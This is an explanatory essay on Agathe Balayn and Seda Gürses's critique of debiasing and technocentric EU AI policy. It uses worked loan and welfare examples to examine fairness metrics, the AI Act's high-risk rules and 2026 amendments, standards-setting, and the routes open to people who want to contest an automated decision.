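# Agathe Balayn on the EU AI Act and technical fixes for AI harms

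## The authors, their texts and the law they address

Agathe Balayn is a computer scientist who studies how organisations produce, use and evaluate machine-learning systems. With Seda Gürses of Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, she has argued since 2021 that European Union policy on artificial intelligence treats political questions about inequality as engineering problems, and so leaves technology companies to settle them. They call this approach technocentric because it traces the harms of AI to data and algorithms and tries to fix them there. They want regulation to limit the companies' discretion and to cover how software companies make AI as well as the finished model.

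Balayn and Gürses both worked at TU Delft when they wrote their joint texts. Gürses was an associate professor in the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, and Balayn was still a doctoral researcher when the first text appeared. Balayn's *Curriculum Vitae* dates her PhD research in computer science from April 2019 to April 2023. The Microsoft Research staff profile *Agathe Balayn* lists a postdoctoral post in Gürses's faculty and then one at Microsoft Research in New York. Balayn and Gürses criticise the hold that Microsoft and other companies have on cloud computing. Balayn's time inside Microsoft Research and the software firm ServiceNow also served as fieldwork, according to Wilking (2026), who announced Balayn's present post on 8 September 2026. She is now a postdoctoral researcher at the German research centre RC Trust, in Jat Singh's Compliant and Accountable Systems group,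 and is starting to study how the people who write AI standards understand supply chains.

*Beyond Debiasing*, a 155-page report by Balayn and Gürses, is the longest of the joint texts. Computer Weekly's *AI cannot be regulated by technical measures alone* dates it to 21 September 2021. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act that April, and the report examines the proposal alongside five other policy documents, including the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI and its anti-racism action plan. Balayn and Gürses describe all six as EU documents, though one comes from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation. All six raised discrimination, often without defining it, and called for less biased datasets, but only a few discussed monitoring whole systems. Balayn and Gürses left out two other popular remedies, methods for explaining a model's decisions and participatory design, because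 in their view both keep the technology and its maker at the centre.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, commissioned and reviewed the report. EDRi was campaigning on the same law, but it printed a notice that the report is not an EDRi position. In the foreword, EDRi's policy adviser Sarah Chander writes that most harms to marginalised groups come from the wider context of discrimination in which AI operates, but she gives no figures. EDRi's summary of the report, *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, calls for a ban on AI services that worsen mass surveillance or structural inequality. The authors themselves recommend banning services that reproduce biological essentialism or racist and fascist ideas of people.

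Two opinion pieces followed. Gürses and Balayn (2022) published *Regulate artificial intelligence more intelligently* with the news service Table.Media on 21 December 2022. In *Misguided*, published in the journal Internet Policy Review on 30 September 2024, Balayn and Gürses (2024) respond to the Act as adopted and urge regulators to shift their focus from AI models to production environments. These are the services, cloud computing, devices, labour and working methods that companies use to make and continually update software.

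### Debiasing, fairness metrics and audits

Suppose a bank decides on loans using a machine-learning model that has learned from the records of earlier borrowers and reproduces the patterns in them. The bank then tests the model on the applications of 100 borrowers under 30 and 100 over 50 from those records, all of whom repaid their loans. The model refuses 30 of the younger borrowers and 10 of the older ones.

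A fairness metric is a formula that compares a model's outputs or errors between groups or individuals. One such metric is the difference between the two rates of mistaken refusal:

30% − 10% = 20 percentage points.

The model would be fair by this metric if the score were zero. Balayn and Gürses also describe a different kind of metric, under which two applicants who differ only in age must receive the same answer. The bank would have to meet a different requirement under each metric, so whoever chooses the metric partly decides what fairness means.

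A bias audit tests whether the system meets the chosen metric. The auditor reports the 20-point gap but doesn't change which applicants the model refuses. Debiasing means reducing that gap. The bank can rebalance the training records and retrain the model, alter the learning procedure, or leave the model alone and adjust its outputs, for instance by accepting younger applicants at a slightly lower score.

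Balayn and Gürses use this vocabulary somewhat reluctantly. They avoid the phrase "debiased data" because a dataset is always biased from one point of view or under some definition. They also distinguish a system's output, which is all that fairness metrics measure, from its outcome. Here the output is the refusal and the outcome is its effect on the applicant, who may now have no car and so no way to get to a job.

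Their other key term, structural discrimination, means the laws, institutions and social conditions that generate individual acts of discrimination. They adapted the definition from the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice's definition of structural racism, and they contrast it with most discrimination law, which looks at unequal treatment of individuals on grounds such as sex or ethnicity. If employers offer young people only short contracts at low pay, closing the bank's 20-point gap won't change those contracts, and lenders may still find that fewer young people can afford a loan.

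### The six recommendations

None of this leads the authors to reject debiasing outright. They ask policymakers to stop promoting it as a silver bullet and to recommend it only for the narrow applications it suits. Their six recommendations, each of which they divide into more specific demands, come to this:

1. Policymakers who rely on technical fixes must define the problem, set criteria for solutions, give guidance on known limits and support interdisciplinary research.
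2. AI policy must limit the discretion of providers in dealing with discrimination and inequality.
3. Regulation must go beyond automated decisions, data and algorithms, to the wider harms of producing and deploying AI.
4. Individuals, communities and organisations must have the power to contest AI systems and demand redress.
5. Regulation must address the control of large technology companies over computational infrastructure such as clouds, mobile phones and sensor networks.
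6. Regulation must protect, empower and hold accountable the organisations and public institutions that adopt AI.

The demands differ considerably in kind. Legislators could meet much of the second and fourth by redrafting articles of the AI Act. The fifth is closer to industrial and competition policy, and the authors say it needs long-term strategy and planning. A fair comparison with the Act has to allow for these differences, because no single statute on AI could have met every demand.

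### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Balayn and Gürses used the term "service provider" in 2021. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

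Each one's obligations depend mainly on how the AI system is used. The European Commission's overview of the Act lists nine practices that EU law bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.

High-risk systems are the tier below the prohibitions. They include AI used for purposes that the Act lists as sensitive, such as credit scoring, sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding access to essential public services, policing and examining visa applications. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, use high-quality datasets to limit discriminatory outcomes, and write detailed documentation. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight and reach a high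 level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, which are meant to turn these general duties into technical specifications. Once the system is in use, the deployer must oversee and monitor it, and both the provider and the deployer must report serious incidents.

Lighter transparency rules cover systems that people might mistake for a human or whose output they might take for genuine. Users of a chatbot should know that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as artificial. The Act adds no rules for the remaining AI systems, which the Commission reckons are the vast majority of those now in use in the EU.

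A bank's loan model and a city's tool for assessing welfare claims are therefore both high-risk systems. A postal service's chatbot that answers questions about missing parcels is usually not high-risk, and the main duty that applies to it is disclosure.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many chatbots. All providers of these models have transparency and copyright duties, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models that may pose systemic risks, because they are very capable or widely used, must also assess and mitigate those risks. Legislators added these rules late in the negotiations, in response to the sudden prominence of large language models. Balayn and Gürses see the late addition as a warning that the next new technique may also require new articles.

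### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules, including the data-quality duties that *Beyond Debiasing* criticised in draft, do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for sensitive uses on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them by sixteen months. It postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by one year. In the recitals, the legislators attribute the postponement to the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the new dates.

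| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for older generative systems to mark their output |
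| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as credit, hiring and welfare |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The rules down to the fourth row now apply. National authorities enforce most of them, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and can fine their providers.

Besides changing dates, the omnibus added the ban on sexual deepfakes and abuse material. It also weakened the literacy duty, so providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. It extended several simplifications first written for small companies to somewhat larger ones. It gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the provider's own corporate group. Finally, it widened the permission to process sensitive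 data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. That permission already applies, more than a year before the high-risk duties it is meant to help providers meet.

Systems already in use have even more time to comply. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service before the new date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and the same exemption covers further units of the same type and model. A bank whose loan model is running by 1 December 2027 could therefore keep it outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The European Union set a final deadline for systems intended for public authorities, whether or not their design changes. Providers and deployers of a welfare tool that a city already uses must bring it into compliance by 2 August 2030, almost nine years after *Beyond Debiasing* appeared.

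## A bank's loan model: what rules on biased data can and cannot do

When the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, a firm that supplies banks with a new loan model will have to look for biases and correct them. Whether this makes lending fairer depends on what the firm counts as a bias.

### Who bears the cost of a fairness metric

In an invented example, a bank receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A 60 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B 30 would. The bank's model predicts repayment perfectly, so the bank approves exactly those 60 people in A and 30 in B. The model is fair under a metric that compares errors, but it has a gap of 30 percentage points under one that compares approval rates.

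Now suppose the bank has to equalise its approval rates but still wants to make 90 loans. It approves the 45 people most likely to repay in each group. Fifteen people in A who would have repaid get no loan, and fifteen people in B get loans they will default on. The bank could also equalise the rates by approving 60 people in each group, or 30.

| Decision | Approved in A | Approved in B | Good payers refused | Defaulters approved |
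|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve 45 in each group | 45 | 45 | 15 in A | 15 in B |
| Approve 60 in each group | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 in B |
| Approve 30 in each group | 30 | 30 | 30 in A | 0 |

The last three decisions all give the two groups equal approval rates, but they harm different people. If the bank approves 30 in each group, good payers in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one. If it approves 60 in each, the bank loses money and 30 people in B have debts they can't repay. Balayn and Gürses raise the same worry about debt, citing research by Lydia Liu and colleagues to argue that equal approval rates may leave disadvantaged borrowers worse off in the long run.

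*Beyond Debiasing* includes a worked example with a similar result, although only to explain a technique. A model approves 150 of 300 women (50%) and 300 of 500 men (60%). To close the gap, the bank refuses 50 of the approved men, chosen at random from those who scored close to the cut-off. Both rates are now 50%, but no more women have loans than before.

Better data would not help the bank in the invented case, because its data are already accurate. Rules on data quality are useful when a model is wrong about people, for instance because the bank has few records of borrowers like them. The bank can't use them to decide what to do about a real difference in repayment. Balayn and Gürses draw on Reuben Binns, who argues that the choice of metric reflects a view of where such differences come from. If they come from people's own choices, it makes sense to compare errors. If B's applicants default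 more often because employers underpay them, there is a stronger case for comparing approvals. The bank can't determine which view is right from the loan records alone.

### When fairness metrics conflict

In the summary of their report, Balayn and Gürses call it "impossible to fulfill multiple debiasing requirements within the same model". They rely on theorems by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. The claim is too broad, because metrics conflict only under certain conditions. A little algebra gives those conditions for the metrics used here.

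Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of its good payers that the bank approves, and *f* the share of its would-be defaulters that the bank approves. The group's approval rate is then *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the model is equally accurate for both groups, so that *t* and *f* are the same in each, the gap between their approval rates is

(*t* − *f*) × (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>).

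The gap is zero only if the two groups repay at the same rate or if *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the bank approves defaulters as often as good payers, so the model is useless. When repayment rates differ, therefore, no useful model can give both groups equal error rates and equal approval rates.

Predictive parity, another common metric, compares the share of approved borrowers in each group who repay. Suppose a model approves 80% of good payers and 20% of would-be defaulters in both groups. The bank approves 48 + 8 = 56 people in A and 24 + 14 = 38 in B. The error rates are identical, but 86% of the approved borrowers in A repay and only 63% of those in B. This conflict disappears if the groups repay at the same rate, or if the model never approves a defaulter.

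A bank can satisfy all three metrics if its groups repay at the same rate and its model is equally accurate for both. If the groups repay at different rates and the model is imperfect, the bank has to choose among the metrics, and the authors' argument holds.

Balayn and Gürses describe a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than White ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that its overall error rate was similar for both groups. Both statements can be true, because two groups can have the same overall error rate but different mixes of false alarms and missed reoffenders.

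### The case against relying on debiasing

Choosing a fairness metric doesn't settle whether anyone should want what the system hands out. If the bank's loans carry ruinous interest, equal approval rates spread the harm evenly. Balayn and Gürses give the examples of subprime credit and jobs in Amazon warehouses, which they say companies have aimed mainly at people in vulnerable positions. They also cite a satirical paper by Os Keyes and colleagues about making an algorithm fairer when its purpose is to turn elderly people into slurry. They conclude that anyone who evaluates a system for discrimination should examine its objective as well as its outputs. This is hard to dispute, but the metric is still useful because a bank with ordinary loans needs to know whether it is refusing people who would repay.

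Bias can also return after the provider has removed it. The bank may start lending in a new region, where its old records are a poor guide, or borrowers' behaviour may change. Engineers may compress the model to save memory or energy, which can alter how fairly it treats different groups. To save money, firms also often take a model that worked acceptably for one purpose and retrain it on new data for another. According to Balayn and Gürses, there was no principled method in 2021 for dealing with biases that appear only once a system is in use. They therefore want continuous monitoring, because one clean dataset or one successful audit is little guarantee that the model will still be fair next year. Monitoring is even harder when the system's parts come from a chain of suppliers.

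People may also face discrimination as members of several groups at once. A bank might receive loan applications from 50 majority men, 50 majority women, 50 minority men and 50 minority women. If it approves 40 of the majority men and 40 of the minority women, but only 10 people in each of the other two groups, the approval rate is 50% for both sexes and both ethnic groups. An auditor who checked sex and ethnicity separately would find no disparity, even though majority women and minority men are a quarter as likely to get a loan as the others.

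The usual technical remedy is to compare the combined subgroups as well. Balayn and Gürses object that this misunderstands intersectionality, a concept scholars first developed to expose how institutions overlook the particular discrimination Black women face. They argue that subgroup membership is only a small part of the idea, because discrimination arises in specific social situations and takes different forms for different people. Checking the enormous number of subgroups that Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed is also computationally hard, and a dishonest auditor could define the subgroups afterwards to make the result look fair.

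The objection is a sound warning about what subgroup figures leave out, but the authors overstate it when they write that such comparisons eliminate the possibility of contesting intersectional discrimination. They quote Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who designed their metric as evidence for a court and left judges to decide which groups to compare and how large a disparity is illegal. They also cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who compared subgroups and found that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs did badly on darker-skinned women. Several companies made their datasets more representative after public audits of this kind.

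The authors' most political objection is that the provider makes all these choices. No rule matches each use of machine learning to the right fairness metric, so the provider selects the metric and the threshold at which the score becomes unacceptable. It can pick both after running its experiments, and it can define the groups to suit itself. Javier Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues studied firms that sold supposedly unbiased software for screening job applicants, and found that some recorded gender only as male or female and did not examine disability or social class. A bank has its own interests in the choice of metric. Equal approval rates may match what the public expects, but they can make the bank's model less accurate and reduce its profit.

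Balayn and Gürses suggest that an outside public authority might have to choose the metric. They admit they don't know how it could choose democratically, and they cite several studies in which people from different backgrounds disagreed about which metric should come first. Independent audits and technical standards could limit the provider's discretion, but someone would still have to decide whether the bank's 15 good payers in A matter more than its 15 defaulters in B.

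### How strong the evidence is

Balayn and Gürses rely on a broad reading of computer science research for their account of the limits of debiasing, including interviews with people who build these systems. Practitioners told Kenneth Holstein and colleagues that they discovered many problems only after launch, even when they had tested a product on users beforehand. One team knew that its image-captioning system performed poorly on celebrities from certain populations but could not correct this because its members did not know what those celebrities looked like.

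Research on fairness toolkits supports the same conclusion. These software packages, such as IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, let analysts calculate metrics and apply debiasing methods. Balayn and Gürses worry that they hide the assumptions behind the metrics. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports, from think-aloud sessions and an anonymous survey, that practitioners needed more help putting fairness problems in context and discussing them with non-technical colleagues. A review of the field, *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), describes how Richardson and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners and then called for toolkits that are easier to use and support more kinds of model. It also covers a study in which 33 practitioners, from ten teams at three organisations, described their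 difficulties in evaluating fairness.

These samples are small, and the researchers asked what practitioners found difficult rather than whether applicants end up better off. Better software could also fix some of the faults. It is less likely to supply the missing knowledge of context, and that finding supports the authors' argument more directly.

Their evidence about policy is weaker. They infer a technocentric approach from six documents, one of which comes from the Council of Europe and so cannot show what EU institutions think. In their comparison of the documents, the tables of harms and causes include the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, but the table of proposed remedies omits it. This is a serious gap in a report published during the debate on that proposal.

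The direct case against the draft Act therefore rests on a few passages. In one, the Commission attributes discriminatory effects to technical inaccuracies in biometric identification. In others, it asks for datasets that are representative, complete and free of errors, and wants providers to be able to use sensitive data to correct bias. These passages show an engineer's view of discrimination, but they are not enough to show that the draft relied on debiased data alone. One phrase the authors took from the draft concerns biased outputs, which debiasing a dataset may not prevent.

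### Article 10 and sensitive data

Article 10 of the Act as adopted meets part of the complaint that policymakers left discrimination undefined. As the European Union summarises the duty in the recitals of its 2026 amendment, providers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider of the loan model must therefore check its data for these biases as well as for completeness. It doesn't have to produce equal approval rates, because a gap in those rates isn't automatically prohibited discrimination or another harm the duty covers. Article 10 also contains no fairness metric or threshold, so the discretion that worried the authors largely remains.

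To find a bias against an ethnic group, the provider usually has to know which applicants belong to it. If the bank in the illustration kept no record of who was in A and who was in B, it would know only that it had approved 90 people out of 200, and it could calculate none of the metrics above. Leaving ethnicity out of the model would not make it neutral either, because an address can indicate ethnicity where neighbourhoods are segregated. This is the main argument for allowing the use of sensitive data, and Balayn and Gürses accept its premise. They write that models are difficult to audit when the protected attributes are missing.

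The argument doesn't apply to every kind of discrimination. Age and sex don't count as sensitive data in EU law, so a bank can compare borrowers under 30 with those over 50 by following the ordinary data protection rules.

The Commission's 2021 draft said that providers of high-risk systems "should be able to process" data on sensitive attributes in order to monitor, detect and correct bias. Balayn and Gürses feared that this would normalise the use of those attributes. The adopted wording is narrower and lets providers do so only "exceptionally" and where "strictly necessary", according to DATUREX's *Recital 70*, a reproduction of the final text by a data protection consultancy in Dresden.

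Since the 2026 amendment, the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* has extended this exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and also to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The bank itself may therefore process data on its applicants' ethnicity to look for bias, where previously only the provider could rely on the exception. It must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
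- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why no other data would have sufficed.

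The newly included organisations may use the data only to look for biases likely to cause the kinds of harm listed in Article 10. They are not required to look, so a bank that does not want to know about such biases can choose not to use the permission.

The change divided EU institutions. A Council of the EU document describes the Commission's original proposal as "facilitating compliance with the data protection laws". The recitals of the final text give a different reason, which is that biases can also arise from a deployer's actions or in systems outside the high-risk tier, such as some tools for assessing permit applications. Europe's data protection authorities supported the aim of solving practical problems with the Act. But the wider use of sensitive data was among their main concerns, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, and they insisted that the changes must not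 lower the protection of fundamental rights.

Balayn and Gürses recommend independent audits with access to data and production pipelines, but they also want hard limits on access to sensitive data for auditing or debiasing. They try to reconcile these recommendations by saying that companies should not use debiasing as an excuse to collect sensitive data, while independent auditors could use it under oversight. They also distinguish measuring discrimination from using sensitive attributes to run services. For example, activists who want statistics on the ethnicity of people stopped by the police are not asking for a policing system that uses ethnicity.

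They also call for research into audits that don't need sensitive data. One existing method is to invent an applicant, change only the protected attribute and see whether the model's output changes. This works if the attribute is one of the model's inputs. If the bank's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, the output will stay the same even when the use of postcodes leads to discrimination. The authors offer no substitute for data about real people in such cases.

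They still have good reasons to be cautious. Many Europeans have been wary of official records of ethnicity since the Holocaust, and the people such records might protect disagree about them. Balayn and Gürses quote a study for the Commission by Lilla Farkas, who found that Jewish and Roma communities generally opposed collecting data on ethnic origin, while groups representing unrecognised communities tended to support it. Better figures for small groups may also require collecting more data about their members, and so watching them more closely.

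The conditions adopted in the Act protect privacy, but they let companies hold the sensitive data and make independent checking harder, which is close to the reverse of what Balayn and Gürses wanted. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep an outside auditor away from the data unless the auditor counts as working for the bank. If the bank deletes the data after each correction, it must gather them again when it updates the model.

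### Bias and discrimination in law

The disagreement is partly about what a law on AI should be expected to do. In *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student paper published in a Stanford–Vienna working paper series, Deman (2026) distinguishes bias from discrimination, two terms that policymakers often use interchangeably. Bias is a computer science term for statistical imbalances that engineers can measure and reduce, while discrimination is a legal judgment about unjustified treatment on protected grounds.

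Deman argues that the Act is a product-safety law aimed at bias and is ill-suited to preventing discrimination. This is partly because the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and used the tools of market regulation. The Act also leaves existing non-discrimination law untouched. In Deman's view, the Act plays a supporting role, and its effectiveness is uncertain because its wording is ambiguous and it has a gap concerning emergent bias, which develops when several AI systems interact.

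This confirms much of what Balayn and Gürses say about the technical character of EU policy. It also weakens their claim that such policy makes companies the arbiters of discrimination, because a court need not accept the provider's metric. Suppose A and B are ethnic groups and the bank uses the perfect model, approving 60 from A and 30 from B. Under EU law, an apparently neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The bank would argue that avoiding defaults is such an aim. A judge might agree, or might ask whether the bank could have assessed applicants in a less damaging way. Deman notes that this justification test is open-ended, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

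A refused applicant in B could therefore have a claim even if the provider fully complied with Article 10. But to make that claim, the applicant would need to know how the rest of the group fared, and the bank may be the only one with those figures or may never have collected them.

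## A city's welfare tool: who judges the system and who can challenge it

A resident who needs housing benefit can apply only to the city, unlike a borrower, who can try another bank after a refusal. Suppose that in 2028 a city buys a new tool that reads benefit claims and recommends whether caseworkers should grant or refuse them. The software firm that built the tool is the provider, and the city is the deployer. Because the tool is a high-risk system, both must examine it before the city uses it.

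### The provider's own assessment

Under Article 43, the provider of a welfare tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside body involved. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, and examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets them too. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. The same procedure applies to credit and hiring tools, and only certain biometric systems may need an independent assessor.

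The firm might even conclude that its tool isn't high-risk. Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only sort incoming documents. A system that profiles people can't be exempt, so a tool that evaluates claimants' finances or reliability should remain high-risk. But the firm makes this judgment first, and an authority may review its reasons only later.

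The legislators explain in the recitals that they limited outside assessment for an initial phase because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to welfare tools without a new law. The critics Balayn and Gürses lend this caution some support, since they describe auditing as a science still in development.

### Companies as arbiters

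Balayn and Gürses assume that people disagree about discrimination for political reasons. If policymakers demand debiasing without settling the disagreement, they leave it to the system's designer, who settles it by choosing a metric and a threshold, as with the loan model. In this way, policymakers "deem technology companies arbiters of societal conflicts". Because a few companies control the largest models, Balayn and Gürses expect those companies to acquire this role in health, education and policing.

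The welfare tool is a harder case for this argument than the loan model. Legislators decide who is entitled to housing benefit, and a court can check whether a particular claimant qualifies. The firm can't redefine entitlement, but it influences who suffers from the tool's mistakes and can make those mistakes look better distributed than they are.

In a hypothetical test, the tool wrongly refuses 10% of eligible claimants born in the country, 10% of those born elsewhere in the EU and 40% of those born outside the EU. The firm can report these results in several ways.

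| Comparison group | Mistaken refusals among those born in the country | Mistaken refusals in the comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants born outside the EU | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| All claimants born abroad, half of them outside the EU | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| All claimants born abroad, one in ten of them outside the EU | 10% | 13% | 3 points |

The firm halves the gap by merging two categories, and almost closes it by changing who is in the sample. If it then sets the acceptable limit at five points, the tool passes without any change to its recommendations. Balayn and Gürses warn of all these moves, and add that a provider could give an auditor artificial records or incorrect labels. Hiring an outside auditor doesn't remove the problem, and they point to disputed privacy audits of Google and Amazon, and to Facebook's ban on researchers who were collecting data to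 study its advertising system.

They consider bias audits a necessary tool for limiting damage, and they want policymakers to turn their attention from debiasing to audits. An independent audit would first screen for the most obvious biases, and a broader evaluation of the system's purpose and use would follow. If a system failed, authorities would have to require corrections, restrict it or ban it. A pass would not prove that the system was harmless. In the invented test, a gap of 30 points is a good reason to stop the tool, but a gap of three may only mean that the firm chose a convenient sample.

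For this to work, auditors need enough access to the data to draw their own samples. The Act requires no routine audit of this kind for the welfare tool. However, market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale, can demand the documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request the documentation. If the documentation isn't enough to show whether the firm has broken the law, these bodies can ask the regulator to organise a test.

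Under Article 82, even if a system complies with the Act, a regulator that finds it endangers fundamental rights must require the company responsible to deal with the risk. The company's declaration of conformity is therefore not final, which weakens the claim that companies are the arbiters. The effect of these powers depends largely on whether regulators have the staff to use them.

### Who writes the standards

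The firm can make its self-assessment easier by following harmonised standards. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a conforming system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a firm that doesn't follow them must show in some other way that its system meets the requirements.

Balayn and Gürses say little about standards in 2021. They object to policies that leave the complexities of debiasing to technical standards bodies, because they think technology specialists are not competent to address discrimination on their own. They do not oppose standards as such, since they also find the lack of methodological standards in machine learning very concerning. In *Misguided*, they claim that the standards resulting from the Act do not account for continuous updates. This claim was premature, because no harmonised standard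 under the Act existed in September 2024.

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who later commented on a draft of *Misguided*, developed the criticism more fully in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the real rules, and that providers would then quietly assess their own compliance.

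Most of those rules are still missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. When the briefing was last updated, on 21 October 2026, the others were still in development, including those for the data and bias requirements of Article 10. The published standard, EN 18286:2026, concerns quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It can help the firm organise its compliance work, but it doesn't settle how many mistaken refusals are acceptable.

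JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined a sample of 143 members. *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 55% of them represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9%, or 13 people, came from civil society. Outsiders can't easily check these figures. The European Commission told the campaigners that its department for digital policy held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

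Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the committee's membership and minutes made public and a better balance of interests. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how the two organisations produced them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and review each standard before listing it. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the committee, but they had no vote or role in drafting. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a standard after it is listed.

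The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she finds no maladministration and considers the Commission's review of standards meaningful, though she encourages the Commission to press the standards organisations for more transparency. The decision answers the charge that nobody checks the standards, but it doesn't establish that the interests on the committee are balanced.

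There is still a good practical case for standards. The Act requires suitable data and an appropriate level of accuracy, but engineers can't test software against these terms without more detail. A standard could require the firm to choose its groups and limits before testing and to publish results for each group. That would prevent the manipulation in the invented test and let regulators compare results across firms.

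Civil society groups can also take part in standards work. Under Article 40, those involved should seek balanced representation, and CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on how they have enabled small companies and societal groups to participate. The CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness reviews its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is intended to widen participation. The Commission must also consult the Act's Advisory Forum when it prepares a request for standards. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Forum elected a co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe in November 2026 to represent non-commercial views. Civil society groups can therefore speak, but they may still lack the time and money to attend years of technical meetings. If the resulting standards neglect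 fundamental rights, the Commission can write common specifications itself under Article 41.

### What the city must examine

Article 27 requires the city itself to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The city must describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect and what specific harms they face. It must also explain how staff will oversee the tool and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Private organisations that provide public services have the same duty, as do deployers of credit-scoring systems such as the bank's.

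Balayn and Gürses said that evaluations should include non-technical criteria and the context of use. If the tool recommends refusals at equal rates but caseworkers overrule it mainly for claimants who write fluent letters, the final decisions will still be unequal. Article 26 requires the city to assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene, and to suspend its use of the tool if it has reason to believe that the tool endangers people's rights.

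The assessment is weaker as a check on whether the city should use the tool at all. The city sends the results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't need its approval. The city can also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one the provider has done. The recitals suggest involving independent experts and representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 doesn't require it. The public can see a summary in the EU database.

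### What a refused claimant can do

The city must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their cases. A claimant who is refused can ask for an explanation under Article 86 if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The city must then clearly explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. It might say that the tool recommended refusal because her income was too high in March, and that the caseworker agreed. If the March money was a loan from her sister, she would then know to contest the income figure.

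She still doesn't know whether the tool makes this mistake more often with people like her, because the explanation covers only her own case. To find out, she can use Article 85, which lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. A tenants' association could also complain, citing many similar refusals. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't oblige it to test the tool.

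The claimant cannot use the Act to overturn the refusal or obtain compensation. She needs to appeal the city's decision through the ordinary process, or bring a claim under data protection or discrimination law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

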